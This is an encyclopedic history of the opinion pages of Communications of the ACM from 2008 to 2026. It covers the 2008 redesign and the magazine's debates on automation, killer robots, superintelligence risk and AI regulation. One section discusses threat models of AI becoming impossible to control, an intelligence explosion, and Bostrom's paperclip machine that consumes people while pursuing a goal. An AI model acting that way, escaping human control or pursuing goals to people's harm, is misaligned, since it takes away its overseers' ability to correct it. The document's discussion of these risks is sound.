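# Communications of the ACM: its opinion pages and the debate on AI, 2008 to 2026

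## How the 2008 redesign rebuilt the magazine's opinion pages

Communications of the ACM (CACM) is the monthly magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international computing society founded in 1947. The first issue came out in January 1958 and had 20 pages. By 2008 the society had nearly 90,000 members, including researchers, teachers, students, software developers and company executives, and professional membership included a subscription. CACM prints news, research and opinion. The opinion pages carry columns, essays, paired debates, letters and selected posts from the magazine's blog. ACM gave these pages their present form in a redesign launched in July 2008, and computer scientists, lawyers and others later used them to argue about the risks, ethics and regulation of AI.

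### The magazine before 2008

CACM published opinion long before the redesign. Its best-known opinion piece is a letter to the editor from March 1968, in which Edsger Dijkstra argued against the "go to" statement, a command that makes a program jump to another point in its code. The fiftieth-anniversary issue of Communications of the ACM (2008) reprinted the letter and reported that the ensuing argument lasted more than 20 years. Robert Ashenhurst, who edited the magazine from 1973 to 1983 and its letters page, Forum, until 1991, recalled in the anniversary issue that he tried to print everything that came in. When a letter criticized someone, he also tried to print that person's reply in the same issue.

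The rest of the magazine changed more than the letters did. In the 1970s CACM was mainly a research journal. It published important papers such as E.F. Codd's on relational databases, but authors waited an average of three years for publication. Under a 1978 plan, ACM moved whole research fields to specialized journals called Transactions, which cleared the backlog and took most of the research out of CACM. Peter Denning, a former ACM president, became editor-in-chief in 1983 and turned CACM into a general magazine with news, articles for practitioners and regular columns. "Viewpoint" began that year. "Legally Speaking", by the law professor Pamela Samuelson, and "Inside Risks", by the computer scientist Peter Neumann, followed in 1990. According to Denning, reader surveys found that most readers turned to the columns first.

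Moshe Vardi, the computer scientist who later led the redesign, traced the magazine's decline to a 1996 decision. ACM's Publications Board wanted professional staff to run the magazine with guidance from an advisory board, so it did not replace Jacques Cohen when his term as editor-in-chief ended that December. The staff was small and the advisory board had little to do, so the magazine mostly published whatever authors happened to send. More and more of it concerned management information systems (MIS), the study of how organizations use computing. Vardi wrote in *Ten Years at the Helm of Communications of the ACM* (2017) that by the end the magazine was essentially "MIS Monthly" and much of the membership had lost interest.

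Bryan Cantrill, a software engineer on the editorial board of ACM Queue, the society's magazine for practitioners, remembered a similar mood. In *Queue, CACM, and the rebirth of the ACM* (2009), he wrote that one past president of ACM had confessed to being unable to stomach CACM even while listed on its masthead. ACM conceded in a 2008 membership letter that some people cited the magazine as a major reason for letting their membership lapse.

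All of these accounts come from reformers. Denning's is less bleak. He reports that CACM then had the third-highest citation count across four categories of computing journals, and that research had left the magazine because the society's leadership approved the 1978 plan. The reformers did not know about that approval when he first spoke to them. But citations are a poor measure of what members read, because MIS scholars could cite the magazine heavily while most members left it unopened.

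### From task force to launch

David Patterson, ACM's president from 2004 to 2006, had heard complaints about CACM while running for the post. He began working to fix the magazine early in 2005 and set up a CACM Task Force in the middle of the year. Late in 2005, its members proposed a format modeled on the journal *Science*, which combines a long news section, columns on subjects such as policy and education, and research papers, about a third of them with a short introduction for non-specialists. Denning had looked into imitating *Science* in the 1980s but gave up when he learned how many staff it took.

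Early in 2006 Patterson asked Vardi, a professor at Rice University, to take on the job. Vardi accepted after some hesitation but held off on adopting the task force's conclusions because its members were all ACM insiders. In the winter and spring of 2007 he took the proposal to the chairs of ACM's special interest groups, the society's divisions by research field, and then to focus groups in New York, San Francisco and London. Each focus group had about 25 computing professionals from industry and academia and typically talked for several hours. Nearly everyone wanted a printed flagship magazine, but they disagreed about whether to rename it.

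Vardi reported that participants uniformly wanted an "edgier" opinion section, and quoted one of them: "Let us see some blood on the opinion pages of CACM." Two years later, in *More Debate, Please!* (January 2010), he gave the remark as "Let blood spill over the pages of Communications" and added that the speaker was joking. The participants' view shaped the plan, although about 75 people in three cities are thin evidence of what a society of 90,000 wanted to read.

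That plan, which Vardi published in the anniversary issue, had five parts: news, practice, research from conferences, refereed articles, and "Opinions and Views". In the opinion section, the editors would retain the most popular columns, add new ones and keep soliciting essays and interviews, with new material on ethics, history, education and policy. They would not avoid controversial issues, and would treat them fairly "by representing both sides of the issue". The Publications Board approved the plan in May 2007, and the ACM Council, the society's governing body, approved it in June. The first redesigned issue appeared in July 2008.

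Denning read the plan and remarked, "It's the same plan we submitted in 1982!" In Denning's view, the earlier plan had lacked money. The Council endorsed it in 1982 but paid for only two editors and one journalist, when Denning thought it needed five editors and three journalists. Vardi instead blamed organization, arguing that earlier redesigns had attended to content and appearance but neglected the structure needed to fill a magazine every month. *Science* had a staff of 100, while CACM had five. Both explanations imply that the magazine had too few people going out to find material.

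### What was old and what was new

Four months after the relaunch, Vardi's *Let Us – Together – Make CACM Exciting* (2008) described Viewpoints, the section now called Opinion, as one of two "successful features" that the new model had inherited from the old. It listed the innovations as Research Highlights, the Practice section, a much larger News section and Review Articles.

The contents pages support this only roughly, because the January 2008 issue was a special issue. It had a "Viewpoint" essay, "Inside Risks", Phillip Armour's column on the software business, a column called "Staying Connected", the Forum and a letter from ACM's president. The July issue (Communications of the ACM, 2008) grouped six items under Viewpoints. Alok Aggarwal wrote on the Indian IT industry, Samuelson on what the law allows people to patent, and George Neville-Neil on programming in his column "Kode Vicious".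 The other three items were a paired debate, an essay on attracting students to computing and the first half of an interview with the computer scientist Donald Knuth. The January masthead listed ten contributing editors, four of whom (Armour, Michael Cusumano, Denning and Samuelson) were among the 15 columnists in July.

The columns, outside essays and letters predated the redesign, which gave the columns more authors. The paired debate was new, and the blog followed in 2009. More important than either, the section now had its own editors. Vardi reasoned that a small board of volunteers with full-time jobs could not sustain a monthly, so he split the editorial board into semi-autonomous sub-boards, one for each section. In the July issue he called it a "working board", whose task was to "procure" good material. William Aspray and Susanne Hambrusch chaired the Viewpoints board, which chose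 the section's writers and had 13 other members. Three of those members, Shane Greenstein, Mark Guzdial and Susan Landau, were also on the list of columnists. Andrew Chien and James Larus, the next two editors-in-chief, sat on the board for Contributed Articles.

### How each format works

The section's board commissions columns, each with a regular author or theme, and readers cannot submit them. Anyone can submit an essay, although the board solicits some. Under the magazine's current *Author Guidelines*, an opinion submission may run to five single-spaced pages with at most ten references, and its author should support the position with facts or "principled arguments". Submissions go through peer review, but the editorial board and the editor-in-chief may accept or reject any of them at their discretion. The magazine also warns that "the 100th article on ChatGPT" will have to offer something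 new. It welcomes controversy and promises to deal with it fairly, but the guidelines do not include the 2008 wording about representing both sides.

In response to the focus groups, Vardi set up Point/Counterpoint, which prints two opposing essays on one question in the same issue. In the first pair, in July 2008, Stephen Andriole and Eric Roberts disagreed about what a technology curriculum should contain. The next debates were about electronic voting, net neutrality and the direction of computer science education in the United States. Debates about AI came later in Vardi's term.

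The arrangement depended on a supply of topics and on two people willing to oppose each other by name, and by January 2010 it had neither. Vardi had expected board members and readers to propose topics, but they had not, and several authors he invited declined because they wanted to avoid a head-on confrontation. Vardi complained that people seemed to find open disagreement in print somehow "improper". Fourteen months earlier, he had praised the section's debates as part of a successful inheritance.

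Letters are the oldest and most limited way to contribute to the magazine. A letter may have up to 500 words. The editors cannot print them all, so they prefer those that open a new discussion, add a significant point to an old one or are urgent. The magazine long ago dropped Ashenhurst's policy of printing everything, although the website partly replaces it by letting readers comment on articles.

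The editor-in-chief also has a page, the editor's letter. Vardi wrote one every other month, often on a disputed subject, and anyone who disagreed had to reply after it was published. Vardi's January 2010 letter, which asked for more debate, illustrated the problem with delayed replies. It discussed a 1979 CACM article by Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, which had argued that formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program is correct, was hard to justify. Vardi called the article "misguided" in hindsight and wrote that the editors had been right to publish it but wrong to do so without a counterpoint in the same issue.

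Nobody had warned the two surviving authors, DeMillo and Lipton, about Vardi's editorial. DeMillo wrote a response, which Lipton (2010) posted on a blog on 11 January, in *Why Do We Need Cyber-Security*, while it was on its way to Vardi. The magazine later printed a letter from both men, with Vardi's answer, under the heading *Too Much Debate?* They objected that an editor had used his position to attack authors who had no chance to reply in the same issue. Vardi apologized for any slight, said that online comments and letters were the normal way to disagree with an editor, and added: "I have not taken a vow of silence." He also offered to publish a new article by the pair and to seek a counterpoint to run beside it. DeMillo and Lipton had the stronger case on the narrow question of a reply in the same issue, because Vardi had faulted the editors of 1979 for printing only one side and then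 did the same on the editor's page.

Blog@CACM was the last part of the redesigned opinion pages to appear. In a July 2008 newsletter, the magazine's publisher, Scott Delman, asked readers to nominate blogs and topics for a website still under construction. Anderson (2008) forwarded the newsletter to an academic mailing list in *Blog Opportunity on Communications of the ACM*. The column *Prepare For Launch* gave March 2009 as the opening date. On 11 March, Reed (2009) wrote in *Blogging at CACM Also* that the launch was still imminent and that several people had agreed to write. ACM announced the site, with a blog section, in a press release of 30 April, which Experientia reposted in *ACM rolls out new Communications website* (2009). The blog therefore opened between mid-March and the end of April 2009.

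The blog's writers are regular contributors and guests, some of them reporting from conferences. Anyone may volunteer or recommend a blogger by email, but the editors decide whom to accept and which posts to print. The first printed selection ran on two pages of the May 2009 issue, as the contents list for *Volume 52* records, and consisted of excerpts with some reader comments. The editors chose to print a selection every month, according to *The Print-Web Partnership Turns the Page*, because the posts were valuable and readers had noticed their quality. Communications of the ACM reported that eleven blog entries were among the site's 100 most popular articles in its first 14 months, more than came from any one section of the printed magazine. Yet 40% of readers surveyed did not know the blog or had no opinion of it.

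### Filtration, curation and their costs

In his 2017 farewell letter, Vardi gave a general explanation for why the old magazine had drifted and the new one had not. Most scholarly journals work by what he called filtration, in which authors submit papers and editors, with reviewers' help, select among them. Authors choose where to submit largely based on what a journal has already published. If it prints somewhat more papers on management information systems, it attracts more of them, and other authors go elsewhere. Vardi compared this to the decline of a city neighborhood, where many households decide separately to move and the neighborhood's character changes without anyone directing it.

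Under curation, editors seek out subjects and people to write about them. By 2017 CACM produced most of its content this way, including everything in the opinion columns, News and Practice. Contributed Articles, the section for longer technical pieces, took both solicited and unsolicited work. It received 202 submissions in 2016, most of them unsolicited, though editors had encouraged a significant fraction. All went through the same peer review, but Vardi acknowledged that solicited articles had a better chance of acceptance because an editor had already picked the topic and the author. Curation takes a lot of work. Vardi had planned in 2008 for a board of around 50, and by 2017 it had about 100 volunteers.

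Curation gives those volunteers a good deal of power over which views members read, especially in the opinion pages. A solicited research article still has to pass review, but a columnist, once chosen, appears in issue after issue. An outside critic can get five pages for an essay the board likes, or 500 words for a letter it prints. If the board overlooks a view, the columns probably will too.

Filtering submissions is no more neutral than curating, however. Under the old system, the people who happened to submit decided what everyone else read, and the result was narrower than anything a board of 100 would be likely to choose on purpose. Editors who curate are at least named on the masthead, so members can complain to them, though it is harder to complain about choices that readers can't see. In a paired debate, the editors choose the question, set the number of sides at two, and decide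 who speaks for each. Readers would not have known that invited authors were declining these debates if Vardi had not complained about it in print.

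## 2008 to 2017: AI enters the opinion pages under Moshe Vardi

### Vardi on automation and jobs

Much of the early opinion writing on AI in CACM came from Vardi. In January 2012 he published an editor's letter, "Artificial Intelligence: Past and Future", and a reader, Robert Schaefer, replied in March. In *From Syntax to Semantics for AI*, Schaefer (2012) argued that programs only follow rules and that somebody still has to choose the problems, write the rules and devise the tests. He therefore did not expect AI to replace human reasoning in the near future.

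Vardi then turned to employment in his July 2013 letter, "The Great Robotics Debate", where he asked whether automation destroys more jobs than it creates. The letter introduced an essay by the writer Martin Ford, who announced it on his blog in *Could Robots and Automation cause an Unemployment Crisis* (2013). Ford challenged economists to devise a model that could cope with rapid technical change and was neither a pure market economy nor a welfare economy.

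Vardi gave his own view in his February 2015 letter, *Is Information Technology Destroying the Middle Class?*, which responded to a paper that David Autor, a labor economist at MIT, had presented to central bankers in 2014. Autor argued that commentators exaggerate how far machines can replace workers, because people can do many things that they cannot put into explicit rules. Economists call this Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi. The press welcomed the paper with relief, but Vardi was less reassured. He accepted that the paradox would probably prevent mass displacement for about ten years. He thought it risky to assume the same for fifty, since researchers were already building machines that infer unstated rules from examples. Autor's own data also showed routine office and factory jobs shrinking while work grew at the top and bottom of the labor market, in the United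 States and 16 EU countries. Autor expected the economy to adjust in the long run, but Vardi thought "disruption" more likely.

Fifteen months later Vardi thought researchers had found a way past the barrier. In *The moral imperative of artificial intelligence*, Vardi (2016) pointed to AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that had just beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol by relying partly on learned "intuition". He then applied the point to driving. Human error causes over 90% of car accidents, which kill about 1.25 million people a year. But close to 10% of American jobs involve operating a vehicle, and Vardi expected most of those to disappear. Saving lives mattered more to him, and he concluded that computing professionals had a moral duty to automate driving and to work with social scientists on the consequences. He also suggested that automation might explain rising death rates among middle-aged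 white Americans, though he offered little evidence beyond the timing. Vardi expected engineers to solve the technical problems of driving within a decade. By 2026 driverless taxis were running in a number of cities, but people still did nearly all the driving.

The entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan was more optimistic about jobs in his January 2017 essay, *Artificial Intelligence: Think Again*. Two hundred years ago more than 90% of American workers farmed, and barely 2% do now, yet more people have jobs than ever. Kaplan argued that automation makes society richer, and that richer people buy new goods and services that need workers. He conceded that displaced workers could suffer for a long time, especially if AI speeds up the change. Kaplan's farm figures are a fair answer to fears of permanent mass unemployment, but they do little to rebut Vardi's evidence on the middle class, because new jobs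 can be plentiful and still pay worse than the old ones.

### The debate on killer robots

On 28 July 2015 AI and robotics researchers released an open letter calling for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", meaning weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, organized the letter. Its signers predicted that if one major military power pressed ahead with such weapons, a global arms race would be virtually inevitable. They also feared a public backlash against AI as a whole. Toby Walsh, who helped publish the letter, wrote in *We should not dismiss the dangers of 'killer robots' so quickly* (2015) that more than 2,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed it by mid-August. In December Vardi put the number of signers at over 20,000, which presumably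 included people from outside the field.

CACM followed up in its December 2015 issue with a Point/Counterpoint, its format for paired opposing essays. Stephen Goose, who directed the arms division of Human Rights Watch, argued for the ban. His organization coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition launched in April 2013 and modeled on the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions. He had already made this case to AI researchers at a conference that January, in *Remarks to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

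Goose objected on moral grounds to handing decisions about killing to machines that have no compassion. He connected this objection to the Martens Clause, a provision of the Geneva Conventions that appeals to "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience", and reported that most people he spoke to recoiled from the idea of such weapons. He predicted that states would race to acquire them, that repressive governments and armed groups would get hold of them, and that leaders with no soldiers at risk would go to war more readily. He also predicted that robots would struggle to follow international humanitarian law, which requires armies to distinguish combatants from civilians and forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians outweighs the military gain. If a robot broke the law, he argued, a court might find it difficult to hold the operator, commander, programmer or manufacturer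 responsible.

Goose wanted a treaty before any army had the weapons, because he thought that no one could contain them afterwards. His main precedent was a 1995 protocol that banned blinding lasers in advance. He rejected the milder option of restricting the weapons to certain places or missions, since commanders in dire circumstances would be tempted to ignore the limits. He argued that a complete ban would create a stigma that influences even countries outside the treaty. The ban would not affect basic AI research or civilian robotics, and would stop only work on technology usable solely for these weapons or explicitly intended for them.

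Arkin (2015), a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, began his half of *The Case For Banning Killer Robots* with the civilians whom human soldiers kill. He wrote that soldiers have committed atrocities throughout history, and that the stress and pace of modern war make widespread obedience to the law unlikely. He argued that robots only have to do better than human soldiers. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when unsure of a target. Anger does not cloud its judgment, and it can combine information from more sources than a person can. It could also avoid "scenario fulfillment", a psychological problem that contributed to the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In a mixed team, it could report soldiers who broke the rules.

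Arkin proposed using the robots only alongside soldiers, on specialized missions such as clearing rooms or countering snipers, and in wars between states rather than counterinsurgencies. People would be able to override them. He supported a moratorium on developing and deploying them until researchers could show that the weapons would spare civilians, and said he was not averse to a ban if this proved impossible.

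Both authors therefore wanted governments to hold the weapons back in 2015, but they disagreed about whether evidence should ever change that. If Goose's moral objection is right, a robot that killed far fewer civilians than soldiers do would still be unacceptable. That would be hard to justify to the civilians it might have spared, and Goose did not address this difficulty. He relied more on his predictions than on the moral objection, and he admitted that nobody had proved a technical solution impossible.

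Arkin's plan has practical problems. A moratorium on development could stop the work needed to find out whether robots outperform soldiers, although he did call for a "robust research agenda". He also wanted to keep the robots out of the wars in which they would meet the most civilians, which reduces the plan's benefit. He ended by arguing that researchers who thought his goal could never be reached would in effect be calling AI unattainable. That argument has some force against anyone who calls the goal impossible, but Goose had claimed only that there were strong reasons for doubt.

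Vardi was sceptical of both in *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, his editor's letter in the same issue. He argued that autonomy is a vague idea, using the film *The Terminator* as an example. Its robot assassin looks like exactly what the open letter's signers feared, but a separate computer network chose its victim, so it was not autonomous by their definition. He added that real battles involve so many people and machines that it is nearly impossible to say which of them caused a death, so the moral line Goose wanted to defend was "fundamentally vague". Vardi granted that Arkin might be technically right, but he expected military designers to keep making weapons more lethal and to treat the protection of civilians as "a minor goal at best".

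That prediction about military priorities is a better argument than the one about vagueness, because laws often use vague terms, as the rule on proportionate attacks does. The ethicist Wendell Wallach, who supported a ban, suggested a way to deal with the vagueness in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a May 2017 essay. States would first agree on the principle that machines should not make life-and-death decisions about people, and argue about marginal cases later. They would require real-time human authorization for each attack, with exceptions for defenses against incoming missiles.

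Wallach also showed how awkward the marginal cases are. An army might load a walking robot with explosives and send it to a military outpost that becomes a makeshift hospital before the robot arrives. The robot needs no advanced intelligence to cause a massacre, but a rule strict enough to forbid it might also cover cruise missiles. His comparison with earlier treaties weakens Goose's main precedent. Blinding lasers were relatively easy to define, and investigators could prove their use afterwards. But engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon, sometimes with a few lines of code, and remove it before an inspection.

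A reader in Oslo, Bjarte Østvold, replied to Vardi and Arkin in a letter to the magazine. He thought Vardi's philosophical difficulty already had an answer in the ACM Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct, whose first two imperatives are to contribute to human well-being and to avoid harm to others. He asked members to consider whether they should work on autonomous weapons, or on weapons of any kind. The code cannot settle the dispute, since Arkin also wanted to prevent harm, but a programmer can decide what not to build before diplomats agree on a definition of autonomy.

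Østvold's criticisms of Arkin are stronger. Arkin had tacitly assumed, without giving grounds, that only benevolent forces would use the weapons and that nobody would corrupt their "moral performance". His own warning to fellow researchers that someone will eventually put any valuable research to military use counts against this assumption. Østvold added that Arkin's reasons applied equally well to automatic safeguards on weapons under human control. This is true of better sensors and faster processing, but a safeguard on a rifle can't take risks in a soldier's place as a robot can. Østvold also suggested that Arkin survey civilian victims of war crimes.

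Vardi had welcomed the debate as the first time, to his knowledge, that computing researchers had publicly grappled with such a weighty issue. He overlooked the 1980s, when many computer scientists opposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space. One of them, Bundy (2017), recalled in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* their argument that a false alarm would probably trigger the nuclear war the system was meant to prevent.

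Diplomats had begun discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. By the end of 2016, according to Wallach, 19 states had called for a preemptive ban, while the main military powers privately resisted one. In 2026 no treaty banning the weapons was in force. The talks were still under way, with a mandate to report that year on elements of a possible agreement.

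### Whether advanced AI endangers humanity

The Future of Life Institute had also published an open letter in January 2015, signed by Vardi, calling for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". The institute later listed a recommended grant of $69,000 for his proposed summit on AI and the future of work (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Moshe Vardi*). Before the January letter, the physicist Stephen Hawking had warned that full AI could end the human race, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that machines far more capable than people might become impossible to control. Several essays in CACM responded to these warnings.

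*Rise of Concerns about AI* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015) came closest to an official answer from the profession. Thomas Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research was a former president. They doubted that there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI system designs a more intelligent one, which designs a more intelligent one again, and so on. They wrote that such a process runs counter to what researchers know about the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning, but acknowledged that nobody had studied the question formally and that self-design might still produce significant jumps in ability. They argued that computer scientists should investigate any way of losing control of AI, even if the risk is very small and far off.

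The argument from complexity is weak. Complexity theory shows that some problems require impractical amounts of computation as they grow, but people face those limits too. The theory does not show that machines must stop anywhere near the human level.

Dietterich and Horvitz wanted colleagues to concentrate on five nearer risks: software bugs, cyberattacks, instructions that machines follow too literally, confused handovers between people and machines, and the effects of automation on jobs and wealth. They named the problem of literal instructions after the Sorcerer's Apprentice. A passenger who tells a self-driving car to reach the airport "as quickly as possible" does not want it to drive at 125 miles an hour. The system has to work out what people intend, and stop and ask when it is unsure. They noted that many stories about runaway superintelligence are versions of this problem. If so,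 the near and distant dangers overlap more than the essay suggests.

Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, argued in February 2017 that the danger comes from machines that are too dumb. He thought predictions of superintelligence treat intelligence as a single scale, like IQ, along which AI climbs past animals and then past people. He preferred to think of many kinds of intelligence, with each AI system very capable in one narrow area and useless outside it. IBM's Deep Blue could beat the world chess champion but could not move the pieces. People who see such a performance assume the machine is clever in other ways and trust it with tasks it cannot do. Bundy wanted designers to build systems that recognize the limits of their expertise and warn their users. He did not rule out general AI in principle, but he had lived through too many cycles of hype to expect it soon.

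Bundy argued that dumb machines threaten individual people but not humanity, except for a dumb machine with control of weapons of mass destruction. Dietterich and Horvitz had similarly written that a system with access to dangerous resources need not be particularly intelligent to pose risks. Bundy also claimed that all the threats on their list come from AI being too dumb, but they attributed the economic risk to "increasingly competent automation".

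Immediately after Bundy's article, Dubhashi and Lappin (2017), in *AI Dangers*, argued that fears of superintelligence rest largely on "mere logical possibility". They said faster hardware does not guarantee a matching growth in intelligence, though some futurists had predicted superintelligence from Moore's Law, the rapid growth in the power of computer chips. Recent advances had come on narrow tasks, and nearly all depended on supervised learning, in which people supply large numbers of labeled examples. The algorithms did not improve themselves in a loop. Dubhashi and Lappin also discussed Bostrom's thought experiment, in which a machine with the harmless goal of making paper clips turns all other resources, including people, into more of them. They complained that he showed little engagement with existing technology, but they approved of recent safety research grounded in machine learning.

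They saw unemployment as the real threat. They cited estimates that automation could eliminate up to half of all jobs in countries such as the United States and Sweden within a few decades, including those of accountants and medical and legal consultants. These estimates are hard to reconcile with their view that AI was too primitive to be dangerous, since machines that could do so many kinds of work would have to be much more general than the ones they described.

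Their estimate of the risk has a similar problem. They said it was difficult to calculate a meaningful probability of superintelligence, then judged the probability "exceedingly small" for the foreseeable future and added that most leading researchers agreed. Agreement among researchers can't show where Bostrom's reasoning goes wrong. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni had made a similar appeal to expert opinion elsewhere, and MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* answered that he had not addressed the argument that made Bostrom's book influential.

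The first published challenge to Bundy's premise was a short letter from Myriam Abramson, which Communications of the ACM printed later in 2017. She objected that four famous systems did not represent the whole field, and pointed to deep learning, which had matched human performance on some tests of vision and speech. She predicted that new methods would reduce the need for labeled data and lead to software that could improve itself. Bundy replied that she had missed his point, and that her letter showed how easily people extrapolate from success in a narrow area to success everywhere.

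Abramson turned out to be closer to the truth about where AI was going. Developers trained models such as GPT on huge amounts of text without labeling each example, and these models could hold conversations, write documents and write code. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, later published in CACM, describes this change as turning AI from an application into a general-purpose technology. Daily Nous's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on a *Nature* commentary in which four researchers, two of them philosophers, went further and argued that some existing systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards.

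Both February 2017 essays depended on the premise that AI is narrow, and Dubhashi and Lappin also relied on a premise about labeled data. These developments have made both premises out of date. They have also weakened Dubhashi and Lappin's claim that AI plays no part in improving itself, because AI systems can now write the kind of code that developers use to build AI. None of this proves that Bostrom was right about the danger, but it removes some of the essays' main reasons for postponing the question. Bundy's advice about misplaced trust has held up better, though it is now harder to follow. Deep Blue's designers could easily say what it was for, but people ask a conversational model about almost anything, and its designers cannot list in advance the questions it will fail on.

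## 2017 to 2022: regulation and ethics under Andrew Chien

### The change of editor

Andrew Chien, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, took over as editor in July 2017 and kept the magazine's structure. *Today's Communications of the ACM*, his first editor's letter, listed core elements that were essentially the sections of the 2008 redesign. He wanted Viewpoints to print reasoned perspectives "that bring out the balance of concerns" in technology and policy. This aim was calmer than that of the focus-group participant who had asked for blood, but Chien kept the paired debates.

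Chien's main addition was the regional special section, a group of articles about computing in one part of the world. The first, on China, appeared in November 2018. The magazine kept the format after his term, and the October 2025 issue had a section on the Arab world.

Vardi stayed on as a senior editor and was writing a column, Vardi's Insights, by September 2017, according to the contents list in researchr's *Journal*. In 2025 he was still alternating on page 5 with the internet pioneer Vinton Cerf, so his column appeared every other month, as often as his editor's letters had when he ran the magazine.

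### The 2018 debate on regulating AI

The December 2018 issue advertised on its cover a Point/Counterpoint on whether governments should regulate AI. Oren Etzioni, who headed the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, argued for regulation in the *Point*. But he called it "a blunt and slow-moving instrument" that politics can easily distort, and he did not want legislators to write hasty rules in response to "alarmists such as Elon Musk". His "middle way" was to leave AI research alone and regulate applications in areas such as transportation, medicine, politics and entertainment.

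Etzioni argued that research would continue around the world whatever the United States did, so a country that held back would suffer economically and militarily. AI is also hard to define, since the term once meant chess programs and now covers parts of cars and medical devices. Harm is hard to define too. A rule against stabbing people would seem to forbid vaccinations, and a program told to clear space on a hard disk might delete a doctoral thesis that has no backup. These examples support his preference for regulating applications, because an agency that oversees cars or medical devices already has a working idea of harm in its own field.

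Etzioni proposed five guidelines, three of which he had published in *The New York Times* in September 2017. The first was "Don't weaponize AI". He agreed with Musk on this, who had signed a letter to the United Nations warning that autonomous weapons would let armies fight on a larger scale and faster than people can comprehend. This guideline is hard to reconcile with his case for exempting research from regulation. If no country can risk stopping AI research while its rivals continue, the same seems true of AI weapons, and Etzioni did not explain why a ban would work for weapons but not for research. He also did not address the problem of defining such weapons, which Vardi and Wallach had raised in the magazine's earlier debate.

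Under the second guideline, an AI system is subject to all the laws that apply to its human operator, and "the AI did it" is no excuse. When a driverless car crashes, its owner is responsible at first, and the manufacturer shares the blame to the extent that a defect caused the accident. Etzioni thought existing law could settle who was responsible. A case from that March suggests how it might do so. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors eventually charged the safety driver, who had no control over the car's design, and not the company.

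The third guideline requires an AI system to disclose that it is not human. Etzioni was thinking of bots that play online poker or spread political propaganda. He cited a 2016 CACM article by Toby Walsh, who had proposed a similar rule. California had adopted a narrower version that September, which forbids using undisclosed bots to deceive people in order to sell things or influence votes.

The fourth guideline forbids AI systems from keeping or disclosing confidential information without explicit prior approval from its source. It would cover smart speakers, televisions and even robot vacuum cleaners, which map people's homes. Etzioni acknowledged that this was a fairly radical departure from American policy and would need new legislation. It would also affect research, because developers train many AI systems on personal data, and a rule about keeping such data applies before anyone has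 built an application.

The fifth guideline is that AI must not increase existing bias. Etzioni imagined a country where 60% of white borrowers default on loans and 20% of borrowers of color do. An algorithm that learned from these figures would protect the lender but build racial bias into its decisions. He wrote that mathematical methods can stop algorithms from adding bias and that regulators should make sure developers use them. This was too confident, because researchers had proved by 2016 that when two groups default at different rates, a risk score generally can't satisfy several common definitions of fairness at once. A regulator therefore has to choose a definition before it can require a method. Etzioni partly recognized this when he added that bias is a sociological issue and that ethicists should help with it. He also wanted people to be able to understand machines' decisions,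 including the risk scores that some courts consult in sentencing.

Etzioni thought that a single AI regulator would probably be unworkable, so he left enforcement to existing bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission. If no agency covered a harmful application, society would have to notice early and assign it to one. He suggested that people start discussing such cases in places such as the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and research organizations that included his own institute.

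Andrea O'Sullivan and Adam Thierer of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, replied in *Counterpoint*. They argued for "permissionless innovation", which lets people develop new technology without first getting a regulator's approval. They contrasted it with the precautionary principle, under which innovators must first show that a technology is safe. They accepted that AI poses some serious risks, but worried that governments would act on speculation about the worst cases and deprive people of inventions that could save lives.

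The two had set out the rule more exactly in a Mercatus paper the year before. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* (Thierer, O'Sullivan and Russell, 2017) argues that innovation should continue "unabated" unless someone can make a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society, and that people can address any problems later. This puts the burden of proof on critics, who must produce compelling evidence before the technology has had much chance to cause harm. The rule works reasonably well for harms that people can see and reverse, such as a fault in a car that the manufacturer can recall. It works less well for harms that nobody can reverse, such as the leak of a medical record.

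Etzioni and Thierer both thought it a mistake to regulate AI in general, and neither wanted a new agency for it, although Communications of the ACM (2018) released a video in which they "present opposing views". Thierer feared that established companies would use such an agency to keep out competitors. Even Etzioni's second guideline fits permissionless innovation, since liability usually arises after an accident. The two positions conflict over his other four guidelines, which would restrict developers in advance. For problems that did arise, Thierer generally preferred "soft law", such as best practices that companies, officials and outside groups work out together. Neither man argued for regulating research.

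Etzioni's evidence was thin. He wrote, without citing a source, that the cars of Waymo, Google's driverless car division, had driven over two million miles and been at fault in one accident. He put this at about a tenth of the rate for drivers in their sixties and a fortieth of the rate for new drivers. One accident is far too few for such comparisons, since by the usual statistical test it is compatible with a true rate anywhere between one per 360,000 miles and one per 80 million. Most of the cars also had a safety driver who could take over. O'Sullivan and Thierer had a harder problem, because the losses they feared were mostly inventions that would never appear and so could not be counted.

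AI law in 2026 only partly separates research from applications. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research and applies its strictest rules to particular uses, but it also imposes duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, however people use them. California likewise regulates the developers of the most advanced models. A commentator in R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* complains that American states are abandoning Thierer's approach for "omni-purpose frameworks".

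### How Vardi changed his mind about ethics

A month after the debate, Vardi agreed with the claim that regulation stifles innovation. He wrote in *Are We Having An Ethical Crisis in Computing?* that the whole point of regulation is "to chill certain kinds of innovation". He added that it encourages other kinds, as car regulation did with safety and fuel efficiency.

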